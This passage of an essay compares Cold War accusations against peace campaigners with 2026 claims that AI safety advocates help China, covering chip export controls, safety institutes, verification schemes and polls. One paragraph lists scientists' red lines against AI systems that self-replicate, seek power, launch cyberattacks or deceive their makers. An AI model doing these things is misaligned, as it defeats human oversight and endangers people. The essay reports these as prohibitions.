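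The wording of the appeal also favored Moscow. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union had a handful, so a rule against using them first mainly restrained the Americans. The appeal did not mention conventional invasions, and North Korea invaded the South that June. In August Rogge, a vice-president of the Partisans, proposed amending the appeal to outlaw all aggression "from whatever source and by whatever country." The leadership never put his proposal to the executive committee.

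Published signature totals range from 273 million to 473 million. They include 115 million from the Soviet Union, where refusing to sign could be dangerous, so they are weak evidence of world opinion. The American signatures are better evidence. Burden-Stelly (2019), in *In Battle for Peace During 'Scoundrel Time'*, reports that more than 2.5 million Americans signed, although some signers lost their jobs and others faced arrest or assault.

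### The case against the Peace Information Center

The Peace Information Center distributed the appeal in the United States from April 1950. Its chairman was W. E. B. Du Bois, a sociologist and historian who had helped found the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization. Secretary of State Dean Acheson called the appeal "a propaganda trick." Du Bois replied that a proposal's Communist source was not enough reason to dismiss it. He was right that the source did not settle the proposal's merits, but signers could still fairly want to know who had written it.

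In August the Justice Department told the center to register under FARA. Its executive secretary, Abbott Simon, answered that it was an American organization responsible only to itself. After a second demand, Du Bois asked the Attorney General for a meeting but got no reply, according to *A Look Back*, an account of the case on FARA.us, a site about the law. The center closed in October. In February 1951 a grand jury indicted it anyway, along with Du Bois, Simon and three others. Each of the five faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

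Prosecutors claimed that the center had published the appeal at the request of the Partisans' committee, which the indictment called the Committee of the World Congress of the Defenders of Peace. They had to prove that the center was the committee's agent, but not that Moscow controlled the committee, because a foreign principal need not be a government.

The defendants first challenged the law itself. In May, Holtzoff (1951) ruled in *United States v. Peace Information Center* that FARA "neither limits nor interferes with freedom of speech," because it only makes people who do certain work identify themselves. The judge compared the requirement to registering for an occupation, such as law or medicine. He admitted that some people might not be sure whether the law covered them, but noted that courts had upheld antitrust law despite the same problem. The comparison works only if the defendants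 were working for someone abroad, which the trial had to settle.

### Why the judge acquitted

The trial opened in Washington on November 8, 1951, before Judge Matthew McGuire. Rogge, a former assistant attorney general, was the main prosecution witness. The center had grown out of a meeting at his home, and he was one of the appeal's original sponsors. He had since broken with the Partisans over Korea and their hostility to Yugoslavia, whose Communist government had quarreled with Stalin. He testified that the center's real purpose was to advance Soviet foreign policy, and that the committee wanted to distract the world from Soviet aggression in Korea.

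Rogge knew the committee well, but the defense questioned him about his own FARA registration. He had registered as an agent of the Yugoslav government and had denied at the time that the peace organization was also his foreign principal. Rogge was one of its vice-presidents, and if he was not its agent, prosecutors would struggle to show that Du Bois was. National Guardian's *DuBois and 4 go free; judge throws charges out* (1951), a report in a left-wing weekly that backed the defendants, says Rogge's testimony collapsed at this point.

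The prosecutors' legal theory was also weak. They argued that the center could be the committee's agent even if the committee did not know it. According to the National Guardian, prosecutor J. Frank Cunningham said a person could become an agent by spreading information for a foreign person, "not necessarily due to any agreement at all." McGuire asked whether Congress had said that salt could be pepper, and Cunningham said it had.

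On November 20, after the government had presented its case, McGuire acquitted all the defendants. He said that sending the case to the jury would let the jurors "speculate on a speculation."

Prosecutors had also tried to use the theory that a person who advocates the same policies as the Communists is as guilty as they are, which Bernard Jaffe, one of the defense lawyers, called "parallelism." The court rejected the theory, and Burden-Stelly thinks this may have been the first time a court did so. Three years later, prosecutors used much the same theory in their second indictment of Lattimore, and another judge of the same court dismissed the indictment.

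The Justice Department never accepted McGuire's reasoning. In its *Report of the Attorney General to the Congress of the United States* (1952), the department objected that he had relied on an older case, which required proof of agency in the traditional legal sense, where one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The department argued that Congress had replaced this definition with a broader one in 1942. On that reading, an American could be the agent of an organization that had never heard of him. Congress narrowed the law in 1966 to require a clearer relationship.

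The center's ties to the committee were closer than Simon's answer suggested, since a vice-president of the committee had called the meeting that led to the center's founding. But prosecutors needed evidence of dealings between the two organizations, such as instructions, payments or reports. Rogge had held office in one and helped found the other, so he was well placed to describe any such dealings. According to published accounts of the trial, however, he spoke mostly about Soviet aims.

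The department's report also shows that the public could have learned little about Soviet propaganda from the prosecution, the only criminal case for failure to register that the department began in 1951. Soviet-bloc governments sent out most of their propaganda through their embassies, which FARA exempts, so the department received no information under the law about what they spent.

### What the trial cost Du Bois

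The defendants spent more than $35,000 (over $400,000 in today's money) and lost nine months to the case. Du Bois, who was 83, wrote afterward, "It is not enough to be innocent in order to escape punishment." The State Department withheld his passport for years. The NAACP declined to issue a statement supporting him, and some of his associates avoided him. Dougherty argues that by 1951 most Black Americans had accepted the government's Cold War stance, partly guided by Black newspapers.

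The acquittal came too late to save the center, which had closed a year earlier. The National Guardian complained that most newspapers had ignored the trial, so many people who had heard the accusation probably never learned of the acquittal. Its editors suspected that officials would count the case as a partial success if it had frightened Americans away from peace work.

Du Bois received support from abroad, including letters from students, activists and officials in China, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran. Burden-Stelly thinks foreign opinion helped persuade the court to rule in his favor. It may have, but the prosecution's weak evidence is enough to explain the ruling.

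In 1961 Du Bois joined the Communist Party and left the United States for good. His accusers could take this as proof that they were right about his sympathies, and he had certainly admired the Soviet Union in 1950. But it does not show that he took instructions from anyone. He had written against war before the Soviet Union existed, and in 1915 he traced the First World War to European competition for African colonies.

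### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and stop making new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Earlier treaties had limited particular weapons and left each side free to develop others. Her plan would have halted the whole arms race at once, and reductions could follow.

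Campaigners began with local votes. In November 1980, voters in western Massachusetts supported a freeze in 59 of the 62 towns where it was on the ballot, including most of the towns Reagan carried that day. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982. That June, as many as a million people marched to New York's Central Park to demand disarmament. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze measure in September, and in November so did voters in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot. Arizona rejected its measure, and California's passed by less than five points.

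### Reagan's charge and his sources

Reagan argued that a freeze would preserve the Soviet Union's advantage in newer and larger land-based missiles while stopping the American weapons meant to offset it. Supporters of the freeze answered that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, since the United States was stronger in submarines and bombers. This dispute was over the policy charge, and either side could make its case without discussing who had organized the campaign.

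But Reagan also made claims about the campaigners. Speaking to veterans in Ohio on October 4, 1982, he said the movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America," who were manipulating honest and sincere people. At a press conference on November 11, he said there was no question that foreign agents had been sent to help instigate the movement. The first was a loyalty charge against a few unnamed people, and the second was an influence charge. He exempted most supporters from both, so evidence of their sincerity did not refute either one.

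When reporters asked for Reagan's evidence, the White House pointed to published articles and government reports. The best known was an October 1982 article in *Reader's Digest* by John Barron, who had written a book on the KGB. Barron described Soviet efforts to steer peace movements through the World Peace Council, the successor to the organization behind the Stockholm Appeal. Those efforts were real, but the article didn't show that they had created the American freeze campaign.

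In December Reagan added that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had been the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981. Brezhnev did suggest a moratorium on medium-range missiles in Europe that month, but by then Forsberg's proposal was almost a year old, and the Massachusetts towns had voted three months earlier.

### What the investigators found

The House Intelligence Committee heard testimony on Soviet covert propaganda in July 1982 and published the record that December. FBI officials told the committee that the Soviets were trying to influence the nuclear freeze movement. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the hearings provided no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the movement.

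The FBI gave more detail in a report that the committee released in March 1983. Soviet intelligence officers had sought contacts among American peace activists. The American Communist Party and the U.S. Peace Council, an affiliate of the World Peace Council, had taken part in the movement and in planning the New York march. But the bureau did not believe that the Soviets had come to dominate the movement, or directly controlled or manipulated it.

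Reagan's supporters could discount Boland's summary because he belonged to the opposition party. The FBI was harder to dismiss, since it was part of Reagan's own Justice Department and had spent decades watching the Communist Party. But the bureau also found that organizers of the march had worked alongside groups that consistently followed Moscow's line, which Reagan's opponents had to explain. No investigator could measure exactly how much those groups had added to the crowd, but the groups could not plausibly account for majorities in Vermont town meetings and nine statewide votes.

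### How the movement kept its support

The charge of manipulation did not stop the freeze campaign, partly because many of its supporters were hard to portray as dupes. Voters had endorsed the freeze in places where their neighbors could see who was behind it. Its supporters also included William Colby, a former CIA director under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and Paul Warnke, formerly President Carter's chief arms negotiator. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, sponsored a freeze resolution together.

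Many Protestant churches joined the campaign. In May 1983 the American Catholic bishops voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter that called for verifiable agreements by both sides to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Reagan's aides had pressed the bishops to soften an earlier draft, and in the next version the bishops replaced "halt" with "curb," but they restored "halt" before the vote. The Catholic Church's long record of opposing Communism made it harder to accuse the bishops of sympathy for Moscow.

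The terms of its proposal helped the freeze campaign most. The Stockholm Appeal had condemned whichever government used the bomb first, when only the United States had many bombs. The freeze campaign asked both governments to stop the same things and insisted that each be able to verify the other's compliance. About seven in ten Americans supported the idea in polls, but most opposed it when asked to suppose that the Soviets could cheat undetected.

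Campaigners therefore had to defend the claim that inspectors and instruments could verify a freeze. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards, and seismographs could detect all but the smallest underground tests. Checking that factories had stopped making warheads was much harder without inspectors inside. But the freeze also covered testing and deployment, so a government that cheated in one factory would still have had to test and deploy its new weapons without being seen. A small hidden stock of warheads might still have escaped notice.

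### The House vote and its limits

In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202. Democrats gained 26 seats that November, and on May 4, 1983, after weeks of debate and many amendments, the House approved a new version by 278 to 149. One amendment would have ended the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a set period.

The House had backed the freeze despite Reagan's accusation, but the vote changed little in practice. The resolution only urged the president to negotiate, and he remained opposed. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a large new missile that a freeze would have stopped. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside. American medium-range missiles began arriving in Europe in November. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan.

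Reagan softened his language toward Moscow in 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating both countries' medium-range land-based missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves, since Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 also transformed the negotiations. The freeze campaign merged in 1987 with SANE, the older group that had barred Communists in 1960.

### The physicists and missile defense

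On March 23, 1983, while the House was considering the freeze, Reagan offered another answer to public fear of nuclear war by asking scientists to develop defenses that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its most ambitious ideas included directed-energy weapons, lasers and particle beams that would travel thousands of kilometers through space at or near the speed of light. These weapons would have to destroy Soviet missiles in the few minutes while their engines were still burning.

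Officials could always tell outside critics that secret results were more promising than the published ones. The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional association, removed that reply by arranging for a study group to see the secret results. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, led the group with Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented a powerful type of laser. Its members held security clearances, and several came from military or weapons laboratories. The missile defense program's office gave them classified briefings.

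The group compared what each weapon could do with what it would need to do. A laser has to put enough energy on one spot of a moving missile to burn through its skin, so the power it needs depends on the distance, the quality of the beam, the size of the focusing mirror and the hardness of the target. Chemical lasers, the most mature type, needed at least 100 times more power than they had reached at acceptable beam quality. Excimer lasers needed at least 10,000 times more energy. The physicists concluded that even under the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack.

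The physicists finished their report in 1986, but it came out only in April 1987 because the Defense Department spent months reviewing it for secrets. The program's officials called its conclusions too pessimistic. They could dispute how fast the technology would improve, but they could not argue that the physicists were ignorant of it or hostile to defense work.

The study group kept its question narrow, leaving out interceptor rockets, the software to run a defense, the cost, and whether the country should want one. The society's governing council separately advised against an early commitment to deployment, so readers could accept the group's physics without accepting the council's policy. A drawback of the method was that the physicists needed the government's permission both to see the evidence and to publish their findings.

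## How AI safety advocates answer the charge

AI safety advocates have to persuade voters, companies and two governments, whereas the physicists who assessed missile defense had one audience and one narrow question. The advocates' answers to the charge can undermine one another. Some back limits on chip sales to China, some present AI as a security problem, some propose agreements that each country could verify, and some reject the idea of a race and meet Chinese scientists openly.

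### Turning the charge on the chip sellers

Many advocates reply that chips affect the American lead far more than safety rules do, so anyone worried about China should start there. Anthropic makes this argument, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group led by former congressman Brad Carson. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) lists the group among the organizations lobbying to slow AI down.

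In December 2026 they came close to getting much of what they wanted. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also limit Chinese companies' use of such chips in data centers abroad.
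- The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, including machines from Dutch and Japanese companies.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

The first has support in both parties. A House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Beijing opposes all three and in July denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

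Lobbying for laws that Beijing denounces is reasonable evidence that a group doesn't work for Beijing. It can't convince an accuser who treats disagreement as a disguise, as Louis Budenz did with Owen Lattimore, and it didn't spare Dario Amodei the remark about divided loyalties. It also only partly answers the policy charge. Chip controls slow Chinese developers, which would let the United States delay longer without losing its lead, but an advocate who wants a delay still has to show that the lead is long enough.

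Chip sellers have recently faced the same accusation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. He had admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, who was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and they are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Megaspeed has spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia's chips since mid-2024, according to a Senate letter cited in Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026).

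On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Representative John Moolenaar said Nvidia's disregard for security had "endangered America's lead in the AI race." In September, Moolenaar had asked whether opponents of data centers were serving foreign interests.

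Huang's admission about smuggling supports a policy charge against Nvidia, since every chip that reaches China adds to its computing power. The charge of Chinese influence is separate, and Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* notes that the allegations are unproven and that the relationship doesn't establish that Huang disclosed secrets or broke export rules. He has argued for selling to China for years, and Nvidia's profits are enough to explain why. Safety advocates ask people not to treat their agreement with Beijing as proof that China directs them, and Huang is entitled to the same standard.

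### The chip sellers' reply

Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. He says in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad." He accepts that sales should have national security limits. Nvidia has a large interest in the outcome, since Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

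A former congressman makes the same case with a historical example in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the export rules for missiles and fighter jets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way, which hurt the American industry. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

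Huawei has grown, but that doesn't settle the argument. Some of the growth would have happened without the controls, because Beijing already wanted its own chip industry, and a count of chips doesn't measure how powerful each one is. The satellite rules were also meant to keep technology from China's military, and the harm he describes came from losing customers in other countries. A ban that covers only China and a few other countries gives buyers elsewhere less reason to switch suppliers.

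Beijing's behavior helps both sides. Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 chips, the most advanced type that Washington lets Nvidia sell in China. This suggests that Chinese leaders won't let their companies depend on Nvidia, whatever Washington allows. It also suggests that they think American chips would hurt Chinese suppliers, which is part of Huang's argument.

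The two sides may disagree most about timing. Suppose China can make one unit of computing power this year, and its production grows 30 percent a year if American companies sell it one unit annually and 60 percent a year if they sell it none. These figures are invented, and they favor Huang's argument by assuming that a ban doubles the growth rate.

| Year | China's total so far, with American sales | China's total so far, with a ban |
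|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 15.8 |

The ban leaves China with less computing power for four years and more from the fifth year on. Someone who expects AI to become decisive within three years should therefore favor the ban even if Huang is right about its effect on Chinese industry. Someone who expects AI to develop over decades, like other technologies, has more reason to agree with him. Many safety advocates expect powerful AI soon, so their support for controls is consistent with their other beliefs.

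The public tends to side with the advocates on chip exports. In a survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 58 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, wanted a complete ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

### Security instead of safety

Governments have done more than advocates to recast AI safety as security. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or create child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for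 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

The change gave safety testing a purpose that even opponents of regulation accept. To test for cyber ability, the institutes ask a model to attack software or a simulated network, as they did with Kimi K3. For biology, testers can ask a model to plan laboratory work or find out why an experiment failed, then compare its answers with those of specialists. They look for knowledge that would help a novice do something that now takes years of training.

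Government testing that can't block a model's release answers the loyalty charge well, because the people raising the alarm now work for the government and test Chinese models as well as American ones. It also answers the policy charge fairly well, because a company can share a model with testers while it prepares for release, so the test causes little delay. The institutes' results also give both sides an estimate of the American lead. But this kind of testing gives less protection than the laws many advocates want, and once the government can act on a failed test, critics can again argue that safety policy delays American companies.

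Critics said the new names left out some of AI's harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had cut bias from its renamed institute's work. Neither renamed institute makes bias a priority, though it can do serious harm without threatening national security. For example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that counted foreign nationality against them.

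For people worried about human extinction, the losses were smaller in Britain than in the United States. The British institute kept working on how people might lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Lutnick's department listed cyber, biological and chemical risks and the dangers of foreign models among CAISI's subjects, but not loss of control. Before the American institute became CAISI, the US government had told the institute's research partners to drop "AI safety" from their list of aims and to work on reducing "ideological bias." The Ford Foundation's label "behavioral sciences" had also been meant to reassure politicians, and it too changed which work received support.

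Landau-Taylor thinks the advocates' whole strategy will backfire. He argues that if they convince Washington that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous to leave to companies, the government will develop it for the military, as it has other powerful technologies over the past hundred years, instead of regulating it to a halt.

Landau-Taylor asks who has accelerated AI development more than the people warning about it, and he cites the movement's own record. Peter Thiel, who met DeepMind's founder at an event on the dangers of AI, and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in the company. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI months after a conference on AI risk, and a foundation close to effective altruism gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

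If he is right, the movement helped create much of the American lead, which is the opposite of what the policy charge implies. That is hard to prove, since others might have founded similar companies a little later. His warning about the military is more persuasive. If AI is dangerous enough to regulate, that is also a reason to get it before Beijing does, and presenting the danger as a matter of national security makes the second conclusion easier to draw. Washington acted partly on both conclusions in September 2026, when it vowed to keep its lead and agreed to talks with China.

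### Agreements that each side can check

An equal slowdown by both countries would completely answer the policy charge, but each would have to be able to count the other's chips and see how they were being used.

Counting chips is the easier task while few factories can make them. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the best ones, so governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory. They could then check its location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server would send a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, too close to be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't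 show that the chip is farther away, since the network may just be busy, and someone who extracted the key could answer from anywhere.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that chips regularly record a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask which stage of training produced a given fingerprint, and repeat that stage to see whether the result matched. A developer who had lied about the training would have to fake a record that still produced a match. The inspectors would need to see parts of the model, so the two countries would need a secure place to repeat the training.

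Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret project uses 1 percent of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the project's chips. If the project uses a tenth of 1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent. Sampling would therefore work much better for enforcing a rule against huge training runs than a rule against small ones.

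Some of this exists already. Analysts estimate the size of large data centers from satellite photographs, and Nvidia's recent chips can produce a signed record of the software they run. On November 30, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software called Fleet Intelligence. Eastland says the software can track the chips' locations for American audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association had earlier called chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia's announcement weakens that objection, though a system run with willing customers hasn't been tested against a government determined to defeat it.

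Most of the missing pieces are those the United States and China would need to verify each other's AI development. No international body inspects AI data centers, and the two governments have no training records that both would trust. Existing tools help the US government monitor its own country's exports, and the Chinese government resents this monitoring. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building such features.

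Export controls also make this problem worse. American tracking software can't track Huawei's 572,000 chips, and if China bought nothing from Nvidia, it would have no chips that Washington can locate. Huang could fairly claim that sales make Chinese AI easier to monitor, but they would also make it stronger, and smuggling shows that sellers lose track of their chips. A treaty would have to cover Chinese factories too, so inspectors would need access that Beijing has never offered.

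Abiri argues that talk of an arms race has weakened support for any such treaty. American officials reject a global pause or strict limits because, they say, authoritarian rivals would ignore them. China's position paper on AI governance warns against any framework that might contain China's progress, which Abiri reads as a refusal to accept enforceable ceilings. Advocates of a treaty must say what the United States should do until both governments change their minds. Some would accept Amodei's proposal to slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Others, such as PauseAI, mainly want the treaty, so their proposal would not restrict the United States until China signs.

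### Talking to Chinese scientists

Some advocates dispute the assumption behind the policy charge, that the two countries are in a race one of them must win. They argue that if uncontrolled AI endangers everyone, Chinese scientists are colleagues with the same problem. The International Dialogues on AI Safety put this view into practice. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and later ones in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The participants include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

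In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set verifiable red lines and developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them. They publish these statements with the signers' names. Max Tegmark and Zeng Yi, two of the four speakers at Bernie Sanders's panel, signed the Beijing statement.

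Openness is the best protection against the influence charge, because anyone can read what the Americans agreed to and judge whether it favors China. The red lines apply to both countries, and none of them requires the United States to slow down first. But many of the Chinese participants hold state posts or advise the government, so critics can fairly doubt that they would publicly disagree with it. These ties are also the reason to invite them, since scientists without influence on officials couldn't bring the red lines into Chinese policy.

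Other people use the argument for dialogue for their own ends. Before his resignation, Huang said that anyone who cared about AI safety must "open dialogues" with China, but he also called American limits on his sales a mistake. An advocate who meets Chinese scientists and supports chip controls has to explain how the two are consistent. One explanation is that rivals can compete over chips and still agree not to build something that would kill them both.

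Rejecting the race framing does little to answer the policy charge, however, because Chinese companies may keep improving their models whatever Beijing intends. Advocates who think the lead doesn't matter can say so, but they have to persuade people who think it does.

### What voters make of the China argument

Pollsters have asked about China and AI many times since 2025, but their questions measure different things. The simplest measure how much people care about being ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent thought it somewhat important, and 22 percent thought it was not important. Fifty-four percent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

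RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on a survey of 2,000 people, reports stronger support for American leadership in AI.

A second kind of question lets people compare goals. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked adults how important it was for the government to pursue each of several aims. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and a little under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking in a March poll paid for by a coalition of artists who want limits on AI.

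Neither kind of question tests the charge, because people can want both safety and a lead. Three polls from 2026 made them choose:

- Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7. A majority preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead in AI. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it on those terms, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, whose text gives no percentages.
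- In May, a poll asked voters to choose between safe, well-regulated AI "even if that means China develops faster" and developing AI as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54 percent chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, 42 to 42, according to *Poll* (2026), a news story on Republican divisions over AI.
- In September, a Politico poll found that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

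The charge appears to reduce support for a slowdown more than support for safety rules. The evidence is thin, since the pollsters used different wording and different samples. The difference makes sense, though, because a slowdown gives up speed on purpose, while most people can imagine a rule with few drawbacks. A March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters also found that most wanted to keep the American lead and limit China's progress, so voters who choose safety in these polls are giving up something they value.

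Answers to the trade-off questions may also depend on which country people think is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was already more advanced in AI, and only 12 percent thought the United States was. The government's own tests put American models months ahead. Someone who thinks the lead is already gone may be more willing to risk it, and might answer differently after learning the test results.

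None of these polls shows whether hearing the charge changes people's minds, though an older one comes closest. America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, but 50 percent still preferred limits. The result suggests that the charge persuades some people but does not change the view of the largest group. But the respondents heard only one side, and people who answer the same question twice may guess what the pollster wants.

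Academic research hasn't filled the gap either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which people in seven countries rated how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation." Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The study included an experiment on which kinds of rules people prefer, but its published findings on support for regulation concern perceived risk, knowledge and trust rather than rivalry with China. The strong Chinese support still helps advocates, since it suggests that a treaty would not impose something the Chinese public dislikes.

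Polls of voters may also miss the people the charge influences most. Members of Congress, officials and donors hear it more often than the public does, and they decide whether a bill gets a vote.

A proper test would randomly assign people to two groups, show the charge to only one, and ask both the same question about a specific rule or slowdown. A third group could read the charge followed by one of the advocates' answers, such as support for chip controls, to show whether that answer restores any lost support. Detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes about 1,600 people per group. Pew's June survey was large enough for the first comparison.

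## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In eight Cold War cases, people faced something like the China charge. The table lists them by date, followed by the three main cases of 2026.

| Case | Charge | Evidence offered | Who judged it | Result | What the accused did to keep their standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Pacific Relations and Owen Lattimore, 1950–60 | Lattimore was a Soviet agent; the institute turned American policy toward Communist aims | Second-hand testimony, the institute's files, Communists on its staff | Two Senate subcommittees and the federal courts | One subcommittee cleared Lattimore and the next condemned him. Prosecutors dropped the perjury case. The institute dissolved. | Testified at length and fought in court |
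| W. E. B. Du Bois and the Peace Information Center, 1950–51 | Unregistered agents of a foreign organization | They distributed the Stockholm Appeal | A federal judge | Acquittal, a year after the center closed | Refused to register |
| Foundations and social scientists, 1952–54 | Communist infiltration, then pushing the country to the left | Grants to suspect scholars, the choice of research | Two House committees | The first mostly cleared them. Only the second committee's Republicans signed its report. | Cooperated, disclosed grants, favored research that resembled natural science |
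| J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1953–54 | Probably a Soviet agent; slowed the hydrogen bomb | His advice, Communist friends, false statements | A hearing board and the Atomic Energy Commission | The board found him loyal, but he lost his clearance | Demanded a hearing and admitted lying |
| Linus Pauling, 1960–61 | His petition served Moscow | Communist support for a test ban | Senate Internal Security Subcommittee (SISS) | The senators accused him of pro-Soviet bias | Refused to name his helpers |
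| SANE, 1960–61 | Communists had infiltrated it | Suspicions about a rally planner | SISS | New accusations followed | Barred Communists and reorganized its New York groups |
| Pugwash conferences, 1960–61 | They weakened American scientists' will to resist | Moscow's control of the Soviet delegates, a donor's sympathies | SISS staff | The conferences continued | Distanced themselves from the donor |
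| Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | Foreign agents helped start it; it would preserve a Soviet advantage | Magazine articles, Soviet contacts with activists | House Intelligence Committee and the FBI | No finding of Soviet control. The House backed a freeze, but policy did not change. | Asked both countries for the same verifiable steps, with prominent sponsors |
| Opponents of data centers, 2026 | China funds or steers them | State media, Neville Roy Singham's money, covert accounts | House committees | Unresolved | Pointed to local complaints. Singham's groups withheld documents. |
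| Supporters of AI safety rules, 2026 | Rules help China catch up | Kimi K3's first place in a coding ranking | No formal body | Unresolved. Government tests put Chinese models months behind. | Argued that rules cost little and chip sales cost more |
| Dario Amodei's slowdown, 2026 | It would give China the lead | The small American lead | No formal body | Leading Republicans rejected it | Limited the slowdown to the American lead and backed chip controls |

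No court convicted any of these people. Congressional committees and the Atomic Energy Commission did more damage than the courts because they could ruin a career or an organization without proving a crime. Vindication tended to come late. The government vacated the decision against Oppenheimer 55 years after his death. Only the subcommittee under Senator Pat McCarran concluded that a main target, Lattimore, had knowingly served Moscow, and prosecutors never charged him with doing so.

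### From consequences to motives

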